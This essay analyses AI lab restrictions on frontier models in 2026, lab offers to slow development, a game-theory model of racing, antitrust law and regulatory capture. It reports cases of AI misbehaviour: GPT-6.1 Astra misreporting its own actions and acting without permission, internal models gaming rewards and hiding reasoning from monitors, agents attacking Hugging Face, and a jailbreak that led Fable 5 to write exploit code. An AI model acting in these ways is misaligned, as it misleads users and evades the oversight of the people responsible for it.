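### Four restrictions in 2026

| Model | Risk named | Who had access during the limit | Who decided | What ended the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
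| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Finding and exploiting software flaws | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic | No general release of the Preview; Fable 5, a later model with strong safeguards, opened to the public on 9 June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Nobody at first; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June | US Commerce Department | The department withdrew its controls on 30 June |
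| GPT-5.6, June | Cyberattacks | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the White House's request | The administration dropped its restrictions by 8 July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Misleading users and acting without permission | No customers | OpenAI | No release; OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic gave the fullest account of a danger when it restricted its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The maintainers of OpenBSD have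 since patched the flaw, which is better evidence of the danger than a score on the company's own tests.

As with GPT-2, restricting Mythos Preview could only help until other companies released comparable models. Anthropic expected that to happen within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol less than three months later and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws.

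Anthropic also worried about what Mythos Preview might do by itself, but this concern affected staff access more than public access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held its first 24-hour review of this kind, in case the model damaged internal systems, before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February. It attributed its later decision against a general release largely to the model's hacking abilities.

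The US government imposed the next restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

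The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

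Both the company and the government could present the outcome as a safety improvement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But if weaker models could do the same thing, blocking it in Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. Anthropic may have accepted the extra false alarms mainly to get its product back. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, plus staff and computing power for joint research. Outsiders cannot tell how much each concession mattered.

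OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 was less clearly compulsory. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked for it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. When the limit ended, a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying that none was needed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Excluded customers who wanted to appeal would have struggled to find out who had made the decision.

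OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gave two explanations for the limited release that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI objected to the government's process, which it said "keeps the best tools from users", but said it was cooperating because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. It also presented a phased release as its own precaution. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it had not turned them into a complete attack, and OpenAI was not certain that its tests captured everything people could do with the model. OpenAI may have believed both explanations, but its objection suggests that it would have released the model more widely without the government's request.

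In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks.

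*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to "security concerns", which could suggest that OpenAI feared hackers, but Jain's complaint was that the model could mislead or overrule an honest customer.

### Evidence that would separate the reasons

If a company mainly fears misuse, it can safely give the model to people it trusts and widen access once its safeguards reliably block dangerous requests. If it fears the model's own behaviour, vetting customers helps much less, because a trustworthy user's agent can still exceed its instructions. The company would then need to retrain or replace the model and restrict its own staff's use. A limit set for commercial reasons will probably end when the model becomes cheaper to run or a rival launches something better, whatever the safety tests show.

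There is some evidence that cost contributed to Anthropic's caution in April. In leaked drafts of its announcement, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder. After their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. OpenAI's sales chief also accused Anthropic in a memo of failing to buy enough computing power, according to the newsletter Universe of AI, but works for a competitor and is not a neutral judge.

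In June, Anthropic offered two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The version with strong safeguards was available to everyone, and the version with fewer safeguards only to selected defenders. The two presumably cost about the same to run, so cost does not explain the difference in access. A company worried about misuse would restrict access in this way. The three-tier programme Anthropic opened in October, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions, is also consistent with that concern.

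For GPT-6.1 Astra, the behavioural explanation fits best. OpenAI does not seem to have offered the model to trusted customers, and it launched a different model instead. The company also had legal and political reasons to look careful that week: Florida was seeking a court order against it, it was about to apologise to Australia for breaking into government websites, and its president was due at the White House the next day. The most useful evidence would be results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of honesty and obedience, preferably from an outside evaluator. A clear improvement would support OpenAI's account, while similar scores would make it more likely that OpenAI had waited for the pressure to ease.

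Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the replacement came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Competition may have influenced the timing, but nearly two months is also a plausible amount of time to correct a model's behaviour.

Rules published in advance would make a company's motives easier to check, but they did not settle these cases. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model fell short of the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. GPT-6 Astra did reach that level, and OpenAI announced a broad release that reserved the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of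 IPOs* (2026). The labs may have had good reasons each time, but nobody could have predicted their decisions from the thresholds alone.

### Meta's case for publishing weights

Meta spent years explaining why it released its models' weights. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that keeping models closed would not stop hostile governments from stealing them. He also said that Meta lost little by giving its models away, because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

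In a July 2025 essay on superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious than he had been a year earlier. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had argued for openness in general, but now it would decide model by model. It signed the open-weights letter in July 2026 but could still decide which models to release, since no signer promised to publish its best work.

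Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for the change, but Meta also had more to lose than before by sharing its results with competitors. It had just set up a superintelligence lab and was spending enormous sums to hire researchers. Zuckerberg's explanation would be more credible if Meta published valuable models that had passed its safety tests than if it withheld them.

### The charge that restriction is marketing

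Critics suspect that labs restrict models partly to make them sound impressive. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool". JPMorganChase was the only bank on the first list of Mythos partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender had summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that withholding the model could benefit Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic had built its strategy on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, but within a few months OpenAI was limiting its own models.

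The Asian bank's reaction shows that the restriction worked as publicity, but not that Anthropic chose it for that reason. A model's danger can be real and also attract customers, particularly when the model finds security flaws and the customers want to fix theirs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, which a company might do to protect important software or to win large customers before charging them.

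Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, rejected the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's statement is somewhat more credible because he had just given up his job. But he was describing a general fear that AI could kill everyone, and a person can sincerely hold that fear while their company uses a particular restriction to sell its product.

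The companies' replies emphasise that limits can hurt them. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. This has some support, since many users complained that Fable 5 refused too much, and in September Anthropic released updated models partly to address such complaints. Marketing is an even worse explanation for OpenAI's two cases. OpenAI publicly objected to the limit on GPT-5.6, and saying that a new model is less honest than the old one is unlikely to impress many customers.

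The accusation is probably strongest for Mythos Preview, where the restriction brought Anthropic attention and a list of eager buyers. Even in that case, the patched flaws suggest that the danger was real.

Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* raises a separate objection, which applies even if the labs are sincere. It argues that deciding who gets frontier models is a new form of power, and that nobody has settled who should hold it. A bank would have had the same complaint if it had been left out in April, when Anthropic chose which companies could search their software for flaws first, or in June, when the government had a say in which customers could use GPT-5.6.

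### Keeping the strongest models inside the lab

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to adopt a much stricter limit and keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought their companies should stop training new frontier models altogether, while others believed the safety problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

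The companies' concerns were mostly about how the models behave. Labs train models with rewards for completing tasks, and a capable model can learn to collect the reward by getting around the rules. Some of the strongest internal models also hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described a middle course, in which companies would offer these models through specialised products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. That would preserve some of the benefits, which can be considerable. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude.

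Labs already withhold some models for more routine reasons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the normal course of research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

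Keeping a model in-house would stop the public from misusing it, as long as nobody stole the weights, but it would do much less about a model that misbehaves. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that many of the known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models it had never planned to release. Anthropic made the same point about the proposal, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

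Keeping models private would leave most of the letters' requests unmet. A lab could do so and still develop the systems that the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement opposed. Under the October 2026 containment letter, a lab would still need to cut off a private model with strong hacking abilities from outside networks.

The conflict with *Pacing the Frontier* is sharper, because that letter is about AI systems speeding up AI research, which happens inside the labs. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, according to a University of Cambridge paper that PYMNTS described. A lab that stopped serving its best model to customers could use the spare computing power to speed up this work. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a version of this problem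 when he signed the letter.

Outsiders would also find it harder to know what the labs had built. Customers and independent researchers often discover faults that a developer missed, but they can't test a model they can't use. A lab can still publish its findings, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but the public has to trust the lab's account. The Cambridge paper, whose 22 contributors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls on policymakers to put auditors inside frontier AI companies. Auditors with access to internal models could check systems that are never released, which a rule covering only releases would not require.

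## Why labs back a joint slowdown but hesitate to slow alone

A lab that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one. Slowing the training hurts it more, because a rival that keeps going may soon have the better model. Lab leaders have therefore tended to offer to slow down only if other labs do too.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up might leave everyone less safe. Felstead (2026), who researches antitrust and AI, quotes the essay in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, along with an older paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others. They called the race a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off cooperating but each believes it will do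 better by defecting.

### The argument as a two-lab game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, makes this argument easier to check. Suppose two labs must each choose to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risks and neither gains on the other. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

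If its rival slows, a lab gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both labs race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together.

Now suppose a lab incurs a penalty for racing. Racing against a slow rival is then worth 4 minus the penalty. If the penalty is above 1, this is less than the 3 a lab gets from joint slowing, so neither lab gains by breaking away. But a lab that expects its rival to race still does better by racing unless the penalty is above 2. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each lab does best by copying the other, so two labs that distrust each other may both keep racing.

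| Penalty for racing | If the rival slows | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow 3, race 4 | Slow 0, race 2 | Race |
| 1.5 | Slow 3, race 2.5 | Slow 0, race 0.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 2.5 | Slow 3, race 1.5 | Slow 0, race −0.5 | Slow |

A lab weighs the penalty by its chance of being caught. If inspectors would catch a racing lab only half the time, the penalty would have to be above 2 to make joint slowing stable, and above 4 to make slowing the best choice whatever the rival does.

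### What the result depends on

The game assumes that a lab that slows alone does very badly. Dario Amodei partly disputes this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract recruits and customers, and other companies copy them. If slowing alone were worth more than the 2 a lab gets when both race, it would do better to slow even if its rival raced. The rival would still have a reason to race, since it would get 4 against a slow lab.

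Racing against a slow rival may also be worth less than 4. A lab that raced ahead and lost control of its model would suffer along with everyone else. If its leaders took that danger seriously enough to value the lead at less than 3, joint slowing would be stable without any penalty. But they may value it more highly, because each lab tends to believe it is more careful than its competitors. Felstead thinks this belief leads each lab to keep going.

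The labs also make this choice more than once. If a lab broke an agreement and its rival then raced in every later round, the lab would gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in each of those rounds. It would not gain overall by cheating if it valued each round at least half as much as the one before. Automated AI research weakens this deterrent, because a lab that cheated might use its temporary lead to get so far ahead that it would not have to fear retaliation.

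Finally, two American labs could keep their agreement and still lose ground to a Chinese lab that never joined. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical abilities. The American lead is too short to provide that much time, so China would also have to slow down, or the United States would have to hold it back with export controls, which Amodei supports. The problem is smaller if, as he believes, Chinese labs keep up mainly by distilling American models, because slower American labs would give them less to copy.

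### The offers to slow down

Labs were making conditional offers well before 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI also suggested, in a statement quoted in the 2023 pause letter, that the most advanced labs might one day need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. Neither document gave a trigger that an outsider could easily check.

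Amodei was more sceptical. In January 2026 he wrote that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped.

Anthropic's essay of 4 June, *When AI Builds Itself*, was more hopeful about coordination. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote it, according to Quartz (2026). They said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The labs would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

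The offer required no sacrifice from Anthropic at the time, since nobody could yet verify a pause, but it made a later refusal harder to justify. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the reason for the offer, because the group doubts that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, labs that slowed down would give up progress for little gain in safety.

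By 12 September, Amodei had decided that the industry must slow down. His reasons were that AI had greatly sped up its own development since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argued that current models give researchers plenty to study during a slowdown.

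His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Outside evaluation does not slow development by itself, but it could provide the verification that the June essay had set as a condition.

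Other leaders supported him to varying degrees. Altman matched the promise on evaluators, and Musk simply agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct" but the details "need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and efforts to make pacing "more than just talk". He also wanted open and closed models to thrive and did not want a handful of organisations to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. None of these replies set a limit on training. The plan's third step had even less support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered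 the Hardest Test*.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The critic Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The game supports him, because an evaluator who catches a lab racing changes nothing unless being caught hurts the lab. Bad publicity might hurt it, but probably much less than falling behind would. Evaluators can also miss things if a lab limits what they see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

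On 30 November, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published competing plans within hours of each other. Amodei wanted a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training or deployment if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards. He also proposed the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to train its successor. Such a law could supply the penalty that the game requires, and it would apply to companies that did not want to cooperate.

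In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. Shared standards would stop cautious labs from losing out to careless ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

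OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, which would give rivals some idea of its progress. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

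OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among the labs, but Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Given the numbers above, a shared standard without a penalty leaves each lab with the same reason to race.

In June, Amodei's company expected to pause if others verifiably did, but in November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent if he meant a pause that China would not join. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone took part. His other reasons for opposing a pause, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely, suggest that he might not.

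### What the labs delayed by themselves

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off "the pretraining of our next model" from November until January. News reports made this confusing. A Bloomberg article carried by The Business Times described a delayed release in one paragraph and delayed pretraining in another. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still use all of the company's current models. The delay will probably push back the next model's release, but Anthropic could make up some of the time after pretraining.

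Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to guard its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had moved earlier. Those transfers could slow Anthropic more than the delay does if the employees stay in their new jobs after January.

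Anthropic was moving very fast when it slowed down. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as in 92 weeks at the old speed. It stopped much less than that, because other research can continue during a pretraining delay.

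The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. But they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is poor evidence that the market rewards caution.

OpenAI had already slowed down too. The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff built new guardrails. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in the November essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

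### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded to the September appeals by saying "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow the frontier whenever they liked because "You are the ones setting it", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He would see their campaign as another attempt at regulatory capture if they refused to slow down until they got the regulations they wanted. He also thought they had selfish reasons for caution, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could bring enormous liability claims.

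Anthropic's delay shows that he was partly right. The company could postpone its training run without a new law, an antitrust waiver or a promise from OpenAI. OpenAI did not need any of these either.

But both delays were short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks and the rest by doing so again. Sacks's advice therefore works only while a lab is ahead. After that, another delay would put the lab behind its rival, which is the bad payoff in the game, and the rival would set the pace of frontier development.

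Anthropic and OpenAI could slow the frontier for longer together than either could alone, and Sacks told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Yet he rejected the antitrust waiver that might have let them agree safely. He accused them of wanting it "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He may have meant that each company should decide for itself, but then each would again have to slow down without knowing what the other would do.

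Sacks wants to use product liability to discipline the labs. It would work best for ordinary accidents, where a victim can trace the harm to a model and the developer can afford to pay. It would work less well for the catastrophes that Amodei fears, since a company can't pay more than it owns and a court can act only after the damage. In the November passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants to keep full liability and add regulation, and thezvi agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

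### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

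A court might be suspicious of a pact to train fewer or weaker models, because it could easily look like a limit on output. In the game, the labs get 3 each by slowing together and 2 each by competing, so they gain from the pact much as members of an ordinary cartel gain from restricting supply. The game leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better models, and the public, who might be safer.

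Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

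The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other labs pause work on similar models until the first lab finds a remedy. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it without considering the safety benefits. The labs would face less legal risk if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, although one lab's failed test would still halt another's work.

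Felstead's main worry is that the features that make a pause reliable, such as commitments, inspections and consequences for defectors, also help prove an illegal agreement. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In the game, if each lab expected antitrust costs above 1 from slowing together, doing so would be worth less than 2 to it, and both would prefer to race.

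In September, Amodei wrote in a footnote that some useful coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin work on safety.

Altman and Amodei were probably talking about different kinds of cooperation. Altman wanted shared standards for safety and monitoring, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from joint safety research by labs that set their own timetables. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Altman's view is therefore reasonable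 for evaluators and research, but not for a binding limit on training.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

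The plaintiffs, who have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky. Their most useful evidence may be confirmation from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

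Even so, companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies agreed to limit their products. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so if they prove an agreement, the court may have to decide whether danger can justify it. Even if the case fails, it could discourage the labs from cooperating. Felstead warns that the prospect of years of litigation can be enough to do that.

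In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from unnamed antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentives to act safely on their own. The Chamber, a business lobby, gave no count of the answers, so they show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

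Government guidance could make research and testing agreements legally safer for the labs, but it would give them little reason to keep a promise to slow down. The September White House accord is voluntary and has the same weakness. A law requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve both problems, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, and the government could punish those that disobey.

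### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of the waiver and of Amodei's proposed law suspect that both would protect the leading companies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In August, Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but the rules in a thriving industry can still keep new companies out.

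The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, and that Anthropic would benefit from weaker competition, including from open models. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years.

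Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation gets him accused of regulatory capture. His main reply, quoted in The American Conservative, was that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers labs that won't cooperate. This explains why voluntary promises are not enough, but not why Anthropic should have so much influence over the rules. He came closer to answering the charge in November, when he accepted that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

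Some details of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. An established company would normally want one federal standard that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules.

The limits on speed would also affect the leading labs first. If regulators blocked models above a capability threshold until their safeguards improved, a lab below the threshold could keep training and catch up. The waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build its successor would delay Anthropic more than a start-up with no such model. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, so one might suspect him of trying to preserve its lead. A capability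 threshold would tend to shrink that lead, though a rule limiting every lab to the same rate of improvement would preserve it.

The charge is stronger against the testing and evaluation requirements, because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. Anthropic's contract with Accenture works out to $200 million a year, which few challengers could match. If a law required every lab that reached the frontier to pay for evaluators on that scale, it could keep new companies out even if Amodei's motives were sincere. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by funding the evaluators through a levy that rises with revenue, which would also stop labs from choosing and paying their own.

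## What the letters have and have not changed

An open letter about AI could have four kinds of effect. Labs might train or release their models differently. Governments might adopt new laws or policies. The public, or influential people such as officials and researchers, might change their minds. Labs might also treat each other differently, for example by sharing data they used to keep secret.

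| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Company conduct | A lab gives up training time or revenue, and the people who decided this credit the letter | An accident, a government order, a shortage of computing power |
| Law and policy | Officials cite the letter, or adopt a request that appeared nowhere else | The same accidents, lobbying, other campaigns |
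| Public and elite opinion | Answers to the same poll question change soon after the letter | News coverage, people's own experience of AI |
| Relations among labs | Labs share data or make linked promises, and those involved credit the letter | Private talks, pressure from government |

Good evidence of a letter's effect is rare, mainly because the events that prompt a letter also affect its readers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. On the day the letter launched, Sam Altman said the world might have to pace AI development. Gold reported that the escaped models were already raising "long term questions" about the rate of progress, so Altman might well have said the same without the letter.

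Organisers also tend to publish letters when people are already worried, so a letter and a policy change can coincide even if the letter had no effect. It is also possible to underestimate a letter's effect. A letter might matter only after the next accident, when an official remembers what a thousand researchers asked for, and by then hardly anyone would credit it.

### The 2023 pause letter

No leading lab adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter mainly asked for, and no government imposed the moratorium that its signers wanted as a fallback. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 that spring, but Altman mentioned this to correct the letter, not as a concession to it.

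Max Tegmark, the main organiser, thought the letter had succeeded in another way. He told The Guardian in September 2023 that it had made voicing fears about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to US Senate hearings with technology executives and Britain's upcoming AI safety summit. But Tegmark was judging his own project, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given politicians plenty of reason to take an interest in AI even without the letter.

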